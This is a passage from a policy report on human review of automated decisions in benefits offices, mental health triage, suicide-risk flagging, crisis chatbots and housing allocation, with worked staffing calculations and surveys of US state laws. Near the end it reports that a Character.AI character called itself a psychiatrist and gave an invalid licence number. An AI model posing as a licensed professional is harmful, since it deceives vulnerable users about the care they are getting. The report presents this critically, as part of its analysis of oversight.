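Sending cases to specialists can make some people wait longer. If only four of an office's forty reviewers understand psychiatric disability, people with those claims wait longer than everyone else, even though the specialists are no busier than their colleagues. The office can reduce the difference by training a few more reviewers for that work or by giving the specialists a lighter load.

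Waits of an hour or two hardly matter for most benefits. Long delays begin when cases arrive faster than the team can review them. Suppose staff cuts leave the office able to review 3,800 of its 4,000 cases a week, a shortfall of 5 percent. The backlog grows by 200 cases a week and reaches 5,200 after 26 weeks. A new case then waits almost seven working days before anyone opens it. Hiring enough people to review 4,000 cases a week would stop the backlog from growing but wouldn't reduce it. To clear it in ten weeks, the office would need about five more reviewers beyond those hires.

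Slack protects a team against a backlog when people leave. If the normal load takes thirty-four people working without a break, a team of forty can lose six and still keep up, but a team of thirty-four starts to fall behind when one person leaves.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) ran short of staff for Carer's Allowance, a benefit for unpaid carers who earn little from other work. Data matching flagged people whose earnings might disqualify them. Between 2016 and 2018, staff investigated an average of 380 cases a month out of 3,220 worth investigating, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into overpayments of Carer's Allowance*. The department had also underestimated staff turnover and the growth in claims, and its backlog of new claims peaked at 52,000.

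Payments continued while the alerts waited, and the DWP later demanded the money back. The NAO found that, with enough staff, the DWP would have stopped the overpayments sooner for about two thirds of the carers who owed more than £2,500 because they had not declared their earnings correctly. Sayce's *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2025) concluded that the overpayments had led to injustice. The BBC's *Extra staff to check Carer's Allowance overpayments* reports that the DWP was still aiming to check only half of its alerts when it decided to add 20 people to a team of just over 70 so that it could check them all.

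### When review is worth its cost

Correcting more outputs than they spoil is not enough to make reviewers worth employing. The harm that review prevents also has to exceed the cost of the staff and the harm of the delay. For an average case, that means

*p* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F* + *K* + *D*

where *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the correction rate and *f* the false override rate. *H* is the harm that an uncorrected error does, *F* the harm of wrongly changing a correct output, *K* the staff cost per case and *D* the harm of making the person wait.

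Suppose 5 percent of the benefits office's 4,000 weekly outputs are wrong, which is 200 errors. Suppose also that reviewers with 15 minutes per case correct 60 percent of the errors but make 2 percent of the correct outputs wrong. They fix 120 decisions and make 76 wrong, a net gain of 44 correct decisions. Reviewers with 3 minutes per case mostly agree with the system, so suppose they correct 20 percent of the errors and make 0.5 percent of the correct outputs wrong. They fix 40 decisions and make 19 wrong, a net gain of 21. If both kinds of error do the same harm, the weekly gain or loss after staff costs, but before counting delay, is as follows.

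| Harm done by one error | 15-minute reviews | 3-minute reviews |
|---|---|---|
| £50 (a small one-off payment) | −£49,600 | −£9,300 |
| £1,500 (some months of a reduced benefit) | £14,200 | £21,100 |
| £10,000 (an eviction) | £388,200 | £199,600 |

For small payments, neither kind of review is worth its cost, and the office would do better to let the system decide and correct mistakes on appeal. A full review is worth its cost once an error does about £1,180 of harm. However, its extra twelve minutes are worth paying for only above about £1,800, so the quicker review is the better choice in the middle row. For evictions, forgoing the longer reviews would cost far more in harm than it would save in staff costs.

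Delay can reverse these results. Every £1 of harm that waiting does to the average applicant adds up to £4,000 a week across the office. In the middle row, the full reviews stop being worthwhile if the average harm is more than £3.55. If each working day of waiting does £1 of harm, a backlog of 5,200 cases does nearly £7 of harm to each new applicant, so an understaffed office could be better off without the review. An interim rule that pays people while they wait can reduce *D*, but the Carer's Allowance debts show that it may also cause harm later.

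These thresholds depend on invented correction rates, and an office would have to measure its own. It would also have to put a price on losing a home or spending months in untreated depression, which many people will reasonably resist. The inequality omits the value of having someone who can explain a refusal and answer for it, so it understates the case for review if the reviewer does those things. It is most useful for comparing types of decision within one office. An average over all 4,000 cases could show a modest benefit even if the office wastes most of its reviewers' time on small payments and gives too little to people who may lose their homes.

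### Sending only uncertain cases to a person

Reviewers could concentrate on the decisions most likely to be wrong. Many systems can attach a confidence score to each output, and an office could let high-scoring outputs take effect without review and send the rest to a human. Instead of giving every case three minutes, the team of eight could give fifteen minutes to each of the 800 cases with the lowest scores.

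This can work very well in theory. If those 800 cases contain 140 of the 200 errors, and reviewers perform as they do in the other 15-minute reviews, they correct 84 errors and make 13 correct outputs wrong, a net gain of 71. Reviewing every case costs five times as much, and the net gain is only 44 because reviewers see more correct outputs that they might wrongly change. Under selective review, however, nobody checks the other 60 errors before they take effect.

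The result depends on the score finding most of the errors. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested a routing rule of this kind on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which sorted 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics. Human coders had already labelled the questions. Yorke compared eight reasonable ways of setting up the task, such as leaving out the worked examples or asking the model to reason before answering. Accuracy varied only from 68.2 to 70.3 percent, but the share of outputs that scored below 0.99 and were flagged for human review ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 percent.

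In the benefits office, that would be the difference between reviewing 36 files a week with one part-time reviewer and reviewing 1,640 with sixteen full-time ones. Rewording a prompt could cause a change this large while barely affecting the office's accuracy figures.

Yorke's default setup flagged 36 percent of outputs. Accuracy among the unflagged outputs was 83.6 percent, compared with 69.6 percent overall, so the score was informative. But about a third of the labels that differed from the human coding went unflagged. When the model reasoned step by step first, nearly every score was close to 1, and the unflagged outputs were barely more accurate than the whole set.

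That last result may partly come from how Yorke obtained the score. The score was the highest probability the model gave to any valid topic code at one point in its output, and when the model reasoned first, that point could come before the final answer. The experiment also covered only one task and one model, with no reviewers, and some of the human labels may be wrong, so a benefits office can't use it to estimate how many errors its own routing would miss. It does show that an office has to test the routing rule separately from the model's accuracy, and test it again after changing the setup.

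Better confidence scores would not solve the whole problem, because they are based only on the information a system has. The file of the man with depression omits what he told the receptionist, so nothing in it suggests that the routine list is wrong for him. Similarly, a system that treats an address as stable will give the same confidence score to a family sleeping in a relative's living room as to one with a secure tenancy. Routing therefore finds cases that are hard to decide on the recorded facts but can miss those that depend on an unrecorded fact.

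### Other ways to save time, and which ones still cover every case

An office could sort cases by severity and review only those where a mistake would do serious, lasting harm. If 900 of the 4,000 recommendations are refusals or cuts that meet this description, spending fifteen minutes on each takes 225 hours, or nine reviewers. This is compatible with a human override requirement if the office sets the categories in advance and the law does not require human review of the other cases. It also keeps reviewers away from small payments, where review costs more than it saves according to the earlier calculation. The risk is that managers will redefine "serious" when the queue grows.

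Batch approval saves the most time, but reviewers don't examine any of the files. They can instead work through similar files one after another, which saves them from looking up different rules each time, as long as they open each file and decide it separately.

With random sampling, people might check 5 percent of cases, or 200 a week. This takes two reviewers a total of 50 hours. If 5 percent of outputs are wrong, they will find up to ten errors a week, and about 190 others will take effect because no one checks cases outside the sample. Sampling takes little staff time to show how often a system fails, and unlike routing, it covers confident outputs too.

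A second AI system could check every case cheaply, and current models are good at finding missing documents and contradictory dates. Whether it can replace the human depends on how often the two systems make the same mistakes. In Yorke's experiment, all eight setups gave the same answer to 908 questions, and 191 of those answers (21 percent) differed from the human coding. All eight used the same model, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right. Repeating an identical setup was an even weaker check, since only 5 percent of labels changed over five runs. A model from another company might share fewer errors, but it would still have no information about the phone call to the receptionist.

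The table compares the options for the office's 4,000 cases, using a batch of 50 every ten seconds as the former Cigna doctor described.

| Arrangement | Files a person examines | Hours per week | Reviewers | Meets a rule that covers every case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes for every case | 4,000 | 1,000 | 40 | Yes |
| 3 minutes for every case | 4,000 | 200 | 8 | Only if 3 minutes is enough to judge the file |
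| Most uncertain 20% | 800 | 200 | 8 | No |
| Serious refusals and cuts | 900 | 225 | 9 | Yes, if the rule covers only those |
| Batches of 50 | 0 | less than 1 | 1 | No |
| Random 5% | 200 | 50 | 2 | No |
| Second AI system alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Even when a person must review every case, routing and AI checks can save time if the office uses them to decide the order of cases and how long to spend on each. For example, reviewers could spend 25 minutes on each of the 800 most doubtful files and six minutes on each of the other 3,200, with a second system flagging contradictions in both groups. This would take about 650 hours and 26 reviewers, 14 fewer reviewers than if every case got 15 minutes. Six minutes has to be long enough for the reviewer to read the documents behind the recommendation and notice what they leave out. If it isn't, reviewers will only be signing off on most cases,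 and the office should either pay for more time or argue openly for a narrower rule.

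## Applying the rule in mental health care

Reviewers in mental health care may have several days to validate an output or only a few seconds. A therapist can leave the review of a drafted treatment plan until the client's next session, but someone who tells a chatbot he has just taken an overdose can't wait for a reviewer to open his file. The table lists a suggested arrangement for each of four tasks, from least to most urgent.

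| Task | What the system produces | Who validates | Time for validation | Interim rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment planning | A draft plan or session summary | The treating clinician | Until the next session | Hold the draft and continue the current plan |
| Triage | A level of care and a waiting time | A licensed clinician who speaks to the patient | One working day | Book urgent appointments at once and hold routine placements |
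| Suicide-risk flag | A name on a list, or an alert about a message | A clinician who can see the record and contact the patient | Minutes for a new message, a few days for a monthly list | Offer contact at once, but hold anything coercive |
| Live crisis conversation | Replies, and alerts to other people | A trained crisis counsellor | Seconds for a reply, minutes for an alert | Let the replies go out while a counsellor joins |

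### Treatment plans and session notes

Treatment planning is the easiest of the four to put under a human override requirement, because the client already has a clinician and a short wait does little harm. The treating clinician should validate the AI's draft plan, since she was in the session and can tell what the plan leaves out.

A fluent summary can make an omission hard to notice. Yang and Ha (2026), in *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling*, used automated rules to compare 139 summaries of Korean counselling sessions with the transcripts and with reference summaries. A small language model, far behind current ones, wrote the summaries being tested. The rules flagged 127 (91 percent) for at least one possible problem. They flagged 57 for including an important clinical or risk term that neither text supported, and eight for leaving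 out terms about self-harm or suicide that the originals contained. No clinician checked whether the flags were right, so these figures are not error rates.

Yang and Ha's framework, built from this material, has seven stages. A service removes identifying details, runs the AI, passes the output through a safety gate, has a clinician review it, enters the approved version in the record, monitors the results and governs the whole process. The gate checks for unsupported claims, premature diagnoses, private details, and missing risks or sections. If it finds any, the output stays a draft until the clinician edits it, rejects it or assesses the client further. The clinician cannot silently dismiss a sign of self-harm or violence, and must record the reasons for her decision.

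The framework also grades AI use from level 0, offline research, to level 4, in which AI acts without human confirmation. Yang and Ha advise against level 4. Before a service moves from a supervised pilot to limited use in triage, it must measure locally how many cases the system misses and how many false alarms it raises.

Nobody has tested the framework prospectively, and it does not establish that AI-assisted counselling is safe. A gate that flags nine drafts in ten would do little to help a busy clinician decide which to read closely. If the gate relied on keywords, as the screening did, it could also miss a client who talks about being a burden without mentioning suicide. The framework's most useful feature is probably its simplest, which is that no draft reaches the record until a named clinician has acted on it.

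### The Illinois act and the laws that followed

For treatment plans, Illinois already has a human override requirement. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which became law in August 2025, a licensed professional may not allow AI to:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication
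- generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without the professional's review and approval
- detect emotions or mental states.

Only the third item depends on whether a therapist reviews the AI's work. A therapist may approve a plan that AI drafted, but she may not let a chatbot comfort her client between sessions, even if she reads every conversation the next morning, because the act counts reassurance and empathy as therapeutic communication. The act doesn't define review, so a therapist who approved a plan in eighteen seconds could claim to have complied.

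Professionals may still use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and billing, and for supplementary work, such as preparing therapy notes or finding outside services for a client. They remain fully responsible for the results. Before AI records or transcribes a session, the client must agree in writing, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count. The act also bars companies from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The penalty can reach $10,000 per violation.

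The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. Its definition of a licensed professional also excludes physicians. Aldhalimi (2026), in *Governing AI for Mental Health*, points out that a psychologist and a psychiatrist may therefore treat the same patient under different rules. Aldhalimi also objects that the act has no exception for tools approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and so applies the same rules to vetted and unvetted tools.

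Other states have since passed laws, and *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) lists five from this year. The table compares Illinois with six states whose laws differ.

| State | In force since | AI that talks to clients | AI that drafts treatment plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | August 2025 | Professionals may not allow it | Allowed after review and approval |
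| Nevada | July 2025 | Companies may not offer AI that delivers mental health care | Professionals may use AI for paperwork and must check it |
| Colorado | August 2026 | Allowed while a professional takes part in real time | Allowed after review and approval |
| Vermont | June 2026 | A professional must review and approve the service | A professional must review and approve the service |
| Rhode Island | June 2026 | Allowed with consent, within an existing clinical relationship | AI may not determine the plan |
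| Utah | May 2025 | Allowed if the chatbot discloses that it is AI | Not covered |
| New York | November 2025 | AI companions must detect suicidal users and refer them to help | Not covered, though a bill is pending |

Two of the other 2026 laws are simpler. Maine requires a licensed professional to deliver any therapy offered to the public, and Tennessee forbids AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals. California's legislature passed a bill similar to the Illinois model, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September (LegiScan, *Mental health professionals*, 2026).

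For an override requirement, the most important difference between these state laws is when the human must be present. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning restrictions on the use of artificial intelligence relating to psychotherapy services* lets AI take part in therapeutic communication only if the professional, the client and the system interact simultaneously, and it states that reviewing the interaction afterwards doesn't count. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) is much less strict. It requires the provider to exercise "reasonable therapeutic oversight" of the patient's use of the system but doesn't make the provider responsible for the system's outputs. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), which also covers physicians, requires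 a professional's review and approval but doesn't specify when it must happen. A therapist who reads a chatbot's conversations every evening would break the law in Colorado, could well be complying in Rhode Island, and would have an arguable case in Vermont.

### Triage and the Kaiser Permanente dispute

A triage system recommends how much care a patient needs and how soon. A clinician should check the recommendation by speaking to the patient, because forms often omit facts that would change it, such as a depressed man's partner moving out.

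Such a call does not take long. Triage clinicians at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health insurer and hospital operator, used to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each patient, according to a complaint the National Union of Healthcare Workers made to California regulators (NUHW (2026)). In that time they took a brief history, screened for self-harm, made a preliminary diagnosis and chose between the emergency room, an urgent appointment within 48 hours and a routine one within ten working days. A service could make these calls within a day of the referral. Until then, it should book any urgent appointment the system recommends, since a clinician can move it later, but wait to act on any recommendation of routine care or a self-help app.

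Kaiser's workers say it has largely abandoned this arrangement in Northern California. Romeo (2026) reports in *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients* that Harimandir Khalsa joined a team of nine triage clinicians in Walnut Creek just over three years ago, and that three are left. Automated and algorithmic tools have taken over some of the work. Khalsa takes almost two dozen triage calls a day and says up to a third are with patients who have struggled to get appropriate care. She also describes delays of weeks and cases where the new system missed self-harm or an earlier suicide attempt. At 23 calls per clinician, the team's daily capacity has fallen from about 207 patients to 69.

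Kaiser denies that its technology replaces clinicians. Its spokesperson told Romeo that licensed clinicians make all assessment, triage and treatment decisions. The union is in a contract dispute with Kaiser and helps to fund Capital & Main, which published Romeo's article and disclosed the funding in it. Union members also hear mostly from patients whose triage went wrong. Their accounts are good evidence that serious failures happen, but they can't show how often, or whether failures were less common under the old teams.

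Some details in the complaint are easier to check. Patients who seek help online for anxiety or depression can complete an "e-visit" of fifteen multiple-choice questions. Seven come from a standard anxiety questionnaire and eight from the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question depression questionnaire. The e-visit omits the PHQ-9 question about thoughts of death or self-harm. Its opening page tells people with thoughts of harming themselves to phone their clinic instead, so the tool relies on patients to recognise that it isn't meant for them. The union had the questionnaire completed four times, with different levels of symptoms, and reports that a referral appeared within seconds each time. For moderate scores on both depression and anxiety, the e-visit recommended virtual therapy.

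A Kaiser article from December 2025 describes e-visits differently, saying that a health professional reviews the answers and replies within four hours. Kaiser told the news organisation CalMatters that it doesn't rely on AI in the e-visit for diagnoses, clinical decisions or judgements about medical necessity, and that patients can also phone to speak to someone (*Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients*, 2026). California's health plan regulator is investigating.

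Whether the software counts as AI matters to the legal case but makes little difference to the patient. If nobody reviews the referral, it determines the patient's care unless he calls to object. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser therapist in Oakland, told Romeo that lack of motivation and lack of follow-through are among the most common symptoms of depression.

Putting a person on the phone does not necessarily solve this. The union says that clerks without clinical training now handle many triage calls, usually in under three minutes, by reading out questions and following an algorithm's routing. If this is accurate, the clerks are carrying out the system's decisions and have neither the training nor the authority to make different ones. Michigan Public's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback* (2026) reports that Khalsa accepts that Kaiser may use AI, but asks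 it not to keep clinicians out of "determining the right level of care".

A similar dispute at Rogers Behavioral Health, a provider based in Wisconsin, suggests that a clinician's signature isn't enough either. Rogers uses an intake chatbot and voice agent from Limbic. Erin Quinlan, a behavioural specialist there, told Romeo that a patient who was at severe risk of suicide and needed inpatient care was admitted to the least intensive programme in her building. Rogers replied that only licensed clinicians make placement decisions. Both statements can be true, since a clinician may have approved the placement from an intake summary that left out the risk.

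The best figures on Limbic come from NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for anxiety and depression. Patients who refer themselves give their details to a Limbic chatbot, and a clinician still carries out the assessment. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalized self-referral chatbot* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) analyzed data on 129,400 patients. Referrals rose by 15 percent in services that adopted the chatbot and by 6 percent in comparable services that did not. The study was observational, and most of the researchers worked for Limbic. It suggests that AI can bring more people to a clinician, but it did not test whether AI can decide what they need.

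### Suicide-risk flags

A suicide-risk system flags patients for a clinician to review. The action a flag would trigger determines whether a person must validate it first. A flag can trigger a check-in call immediately, because these calls rarely do harm. A clinician needs to assess a flag before it can lead to a locked ward or a police visit.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs has run a programme of this kind, REACH VET, since 2017. Each month a model uses health records to identify the 0.1 percent of patients at highest predicted risk of suicide. A coordinator passes the names to the patients' clinicians, who review their treatment and contact them. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) evaluated the programme in *JAMA Network Open* using data on 173,313 patients. They found that flagged patients attended more outpatient appointments, had more safety plans, and had fewer psychiatric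 admissions and recorded suicide attempts. They found no difference in deaths. The evaluation was not a randomised trial, and it measured the model and the clinicians' outreach together, so it can't show what the human review contributed.

Most flags for suicide risk are false alarms, even from a good model, because suicide attempts are rare. Suppose a service has 100,000 patients, of whom 200 will attempt suicide in the next year. A model flags 1,000 patients, including 60 of the 200. The flagged patients are 30 times as likely as the average patient to attempt suicide, but 94 percent of them will not. A clinician who works through the list will find that dismissing a flag nearly always turns out to be safe, and may start dismissing flags without looking. Services should therefore require staff to contact the patient or give a specific reason before closing a flag. The model also misses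 140 patients who will attempt suicide, so the service needs to check a sample of unflagged patients too.

Alerts about a new message are more urgent. If a patient uses his clinic's app to write that he can't go on, a monthly list is too slow to help. Someone on duty should read the message within minutes, and the app should show a crisis line immediately.

Illinois law may bar therapists from using some flags of this kind, because its ban on letting AI detect "emotions or mental states" has no exception for outputs that a professional reviews. A model that predicts suicide attempts from past admissions and prescriptions might fall outside the ban, but one that scans session notes for signs of despair probably falls within it. Flagging a possible risk for a clinician to check is among the safer uses of AI in therapy, and legislators could permit it by adding "without review" to the ban.

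### Live conversation with someone in crisis

If the rule were applied literally to a crisis chat, a counsellor would have to approve every message before it went out. Suppose a conversation has 40 replies and the counsellor needs 45 seconds to read each one in context and approve it. The person in crisis then spends an extra 30 minutes waiting, and longer if the counsellor is watching three conversations. That person may take the silence as a sign that nobody is there.

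A counsellor who must approve every message could shorten the waits by skimming, but then she would be approving messages she had barely read. Approving messages one at a time also makes it easier to miss a conversation that is getting worse, because each reply may be harmless on its own. A counsellor who has read enough to judge the next reply could usually write it herself in about the same time, so a service with enough counsellors to approve every message has enough for them to hold the conversations themselves.

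In a trial of the chatbot Therabot, staff caught problems by reviewing its messages after it sent them. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) gave 106 adults access to Therabot and compared them with 104 on a waiting list. All the participants had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and symptoms improved more in the group with access. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice.

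That is roughly one intervention for every four participants. A service with 100,000 similar users would need about 26,000 interventions over a comparable period, and would also have to read or screen every other message. The 13 corrections came after participants had seen the bad replies. This delay is tolerable for most poor advice but not for a message that encourages self-harm, so a live service needs both human monitoring and automatic limits on what the system can send.

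In a crisis, it is better to have the counsellor on the loop for replies and in the loop for serious steps. The system keeps talking to the person, asks directly about suicide, shows a crisis line and alerts a counsellor, who joins within a minute or two and takes over. The system should not end the conversation or send anyone to the person's home on its own.

#### Alerting families and sending police

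Letting the system call for help itself saves time when every minute may matter, but it can also send police to many people who are not in danger. Suppose the system handles a million conversations, of which 1,000 involve immediate danger. It detects 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. If it sends police for every flag, they go to 900 people in danger and 9,990 who are not. Some of the second group were joking, writing fiction or describing how they felt years ago.

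A police visit can do serious harm. About a fifth of the people in the *Washington Post*'s database of fatal police shootings in the US had shown signs of mental illness. A visit may also end in a hospital stay the person neither needs nor wants. People who learn that a chatbot can send officers may stop telling it, or anyone, about suicidal thoughts.

If reviewers spend five minutes on each of the 10,890 alerts, they need about 900 hours. Suppose they dismiss 95 percent of the false alarms and wrongly dismiss 5 percent of the real ones. The police then visit about 500 people who are not in danger, down from 9,990. But 45 people who are in danger get no visit, and the other 855 wait five minutes longer. Review is clearly better on these numbers if most alerts concern suicidal thoughts, but it is harder to defend when someone gives an address and writes that he has swallowed a bottle of pills.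 In that case the service should call an ambulance at once and have a reviewer check the conversation while it is on the way.

Volume is a bigger problem for general chatbots. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It reported 800 million weekly users that month, so that is 1.2 million people a week. At ten minutes each, reviewing one conversation per person would take 200,000 hours a week. If each reviewer spends 25.5 hours a week on cases, as in the benefits office, the work would require about 7,800 reviewers.

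OpenAI has used human reviewers more selectively. When it introduced parental controls in September 2025, it said a small team of trained reviewers would look at signs of acute distress in a teenager before the company alerted the parents. The month before, it had said that its reviewers could tell the police about a user who posed an imminent threat to others, but that it did not refer cases of self-harm to them, out of respect for users' privacy. Human review also makes sense for alerts to parents, because an alert can endanger a teenager whose distress is about what happens at home.

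### People who use a chatbot on their own

Many people never reach a service that could assign them a reviewer. In a US survey of 1,058 adolescents and young adults cited by Aldhalimi, 13 percent had used generative AI for mental health advice. Two thirds of these users did so at least monthly, and 93 percent found the advice helpful, though advice that users find helpful may still be unsafe.

State laws mostly do not cover this kind of use, so a patient of a regulated clinic in Illinois, Colorado or New York can still get advice from a general chatbot that no human has reviewed. The Illinois act restricts clinicians and anyone who offers therapy, but not a general assistant that makes no such offer, even if someone talks to it about his depression every night. Colorado regulates what companies claim about their chatbots, and bars them from presenting an AI system as a therapist or implying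 that conversations have the confidentiality of therapy. New York comes closest with its duty to detect suicidal users, but the duty applies to AI companions, and no human has to look at the conversation when a user is referred to a hotline.

Older laws cover some of the worst cases. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, for practising medicine without a licence. A state investigator had found a character that called itself a psychiatrist and gave an invalid licence number, according to Lopopolo's *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI* (2026). Such a lawsuit can stop a chatbot from posing as a doctor, but it doesn't apply to one that gives the same advice without claiming a licence.

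The human override requirement would not work for general chatbots, because there is no office to employ the reviewer and often no decision to validate. Rhode Island has a small but practical provision for chatbot users who also have a therapist. If a client mentions using AI software on his own initiative, the therapist may discuss it and is responsible for monitoring the client's safety and explaining the software's risks.

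### Safety when clinicians are scarce

The strongest objection to these safeguards is that there are too few clinicians to provide them. Aldhalimi reports that about 40 percent of American adolescents who need mental health care get none. For them, the alternative to an unreviewed chatbot may be no help. Aldhalimi also warns that a strict law like the Illinois act could discourage clinicians from using AI even where it is legal and would save them time, since they have to work out for themselves which uses the law allows.

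The objection is weakest for triage, where review takes little time compared with the treatment that follows. Fifteen-minute calls for 1,000 referrals take 250 hours. If a course of therapy is eight one-hour sessions, clinicians could treat 31 more people in that time, so the calls save time overall if they prevent more than 31 wasted courses. Quinlan estimated that her groups at Rogers, which usually have at least eight members, typically include at least one person who should not be there. If one placement in eight were wrong, 125 of the 1,000 patients would start the wrong treatment. Correcting a quarter of those placements would make up for the time spent on calls, provided the calls introduced no new errors. Her estimate covers only one building and is weak evidence, but any service can count its own misplaced patients.

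An app or chatbot is worth offering to people on a waiting list if it adds to their care. Kaiser refers some patients to a 12-week digital programme that includes up to four sessions with a therapist. Its workers told Romeo that such programmes help some people, but Marcucci-Morris has seen patients finish the 12 weeks more depressed than when they started. If these patients lost their place in the queue by joining the programme, they have to start waiting again three months later. The man with depression should be able to use an app from the first day of his wait and still see a therapist in week fourteen, or sooner if his answers in the app get worse and a clinician who reads them agrees that he should.

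## Applying the rule to benefits, housing and other scarce help

A man with depression waits fourteen weeks for therapy because the service has too few therapists. If a clinician moves him up the list, somebody else waits longer. A disability payment is different, because everyone who meets the conditions is entitled to it. A caseworker who reverses a wrongful refusal costs the agency money but takes nothing from the next applicant. A human override requirement can cover both kinds of help, but the reviewer's job is harder when the help is scarce.

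### Entitlements

To decide whether someone is entitled to food assistance or unemployment pay, a reviewer needs the applicant's file and the rules. She doesn't need to know who else has applied, so validating one case at a time suits entitlements well.

*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) lists the harms that such review should prevent. AI systems have ended benefits for eligible people, falsely accused others of fraud, delayed urgent help and made it harder to reach a caseworker. Lawsuits over the Michigan fraud system mentioned earlier left the state liable for $75 million. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban wrote it for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights organisation, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, which supports frontline advocates. Because the report collects failures, it can't show how often these systems work well.

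A reviewer who checks proposed refusals would catch only some of these harms. Many facial recognition systems that agencies use to confirm identity work less well on darker skin, for example, and an applicant who gives up after several failed scans may never have a file for anyone to review. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban therefore want more people involved than the reviewer, starting before the agency decides to buy a system:

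- people who apply for or receive benefits, and their advocates, who can tell when a system has matched them with someone else's record
- agency staff, especially caseworkers, who are well placed to spot problems but usually have little power over the agency's practices
- developers, who have a lot of influence over the system but may know little about benefits.

One proposal is to give recipients formal powers, including at least the power to obtain information from the agency and its contractors. Agencies should also pay recipients for this work without counting the money against their benefits.

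Involving people with authority over the system matters because some errors repeat. The report gives the example of a system that regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. If it does this to 400 people and reviewers correct 60 percent of the cases, 160 people still get too little care, and the reviewers have to make the same 240 corrections again next year. Changing the system would help all 400 and free the reviewers for other files.

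Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also suggest that agencies consider presuming a positive decision when a review runs late. Like the provisional grants described earlier, this can work for a weekly payment but not for the nine flats.

### A Dutch caseworker with the final say

Avola, a tool that helps a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare, is an example of how an entitlement can be validated. It is a rule engine, which is software that applies explicit rules to each applicant's data. People translated the welfare laws into these rules, and legal experts check the translation. According to the city's public register of algorithms, Avola only supports caseworkers, who make the final decision.

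In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined this arrangement with eight people from the city, the municipal ombudsman and civil society organisations. One participant pointed out that the register doesn't describe the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They might be short of time, and if they disagree with Avola, they might have to write a justification for quality assurance staff to check. None of the eight was a caseworker, so the study cannot show whether these pressures change decisions.

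The researchers also considered a hypothetical failure in which a government database is out of date, Avola applies the law correctly to the wrong facts, and the caseworker accepts the result because she thinks of the tool as the law itself. They found no evidence in the city's impact assessment that Avola had violated anyone's rights, but the assessment contained no error rate. When asked how the city measured errors, staff had written that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

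With a rule engine, the caseworker probably adds most by checking the facts. Suppose the database shows that an applicant lives with a partner who left in March. The caseworker can catch that error by phoning the applicant, if there is time, but not by rereading the statute.

### Who loses when someone else gains

Suppose forty families want the nine flats. The housing office sorts them into three bands by need, serves the bands in order, and draws lots in the band where the flats run out. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, call this hierarchical prioritisation. The last column shows what happens if a reviewer moves one family from the bottom band to the top.

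| Band | Families | Chance of a flat | Chance after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Middle | 10 | 50% | 40% |
| Bottom | 26 | 0% | 0% |

The top band now gets five flats, which leaves four for the middle band. The chance of getting a flat falls by ten percentage points for each of the ten families in that band, a combined loss of one flat. A reviewer who opens only the file of the family she is moving doesn't see this loss. She may be right that the family's need is greater than its band suggests and still make the allocation worse, because she hasn't compared it with the families whose chances fall.

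The comparison is easier to make if the office ranks families individually. When the officer wants to give a flat to the mother who scored 48, the screen should show the ninth-ranked family, who would lose their flat, and the others just above and below the cutoff. The officer then has to decide which family should go without. Each override takes longer because she has to read several files. She may also become more reluctant to override, which is reasonable if the ninth family is sleeping in a car.

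She can make this choice only while all the flats are still free, so someone should validate the nine offers together before the office makes the first.

### Validating the ranking rule

Comparing files carefully does not settle what the ranking is supposed to achieve. Suppose an office has one place in supported housing and two applicants. The first has a 90 percent risk of becoming homeless again, which the place would cut to 80 percent. The second has a 50 percent risk, which it would cut to 10 percent. The first applicant ranks higher by risk and the second by benefit, even if the predictions are perfect.

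Designers often settle this question without discussing it. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) found that 75.9 percent of the algorithms it reviewed predicted outcomes such as a person's vulnerability to decide who should come first. It criticizes many of them for treating a prediction of need or risk as if it were a decision about who should get housing.

Since 2020, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a score to prioritise people for housing. According to Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, it combines the predicted chances of three events in the next twelve months: a stay in jail, a publicly funded hospital stay for a mental health or addiction problem, and four or more publicly funded emergency room visits. The choice of what to predict matters because a homeless person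 who is unlikely to experience any of these events scores low however badly she needs a home, even if a reviewer corrects her data.

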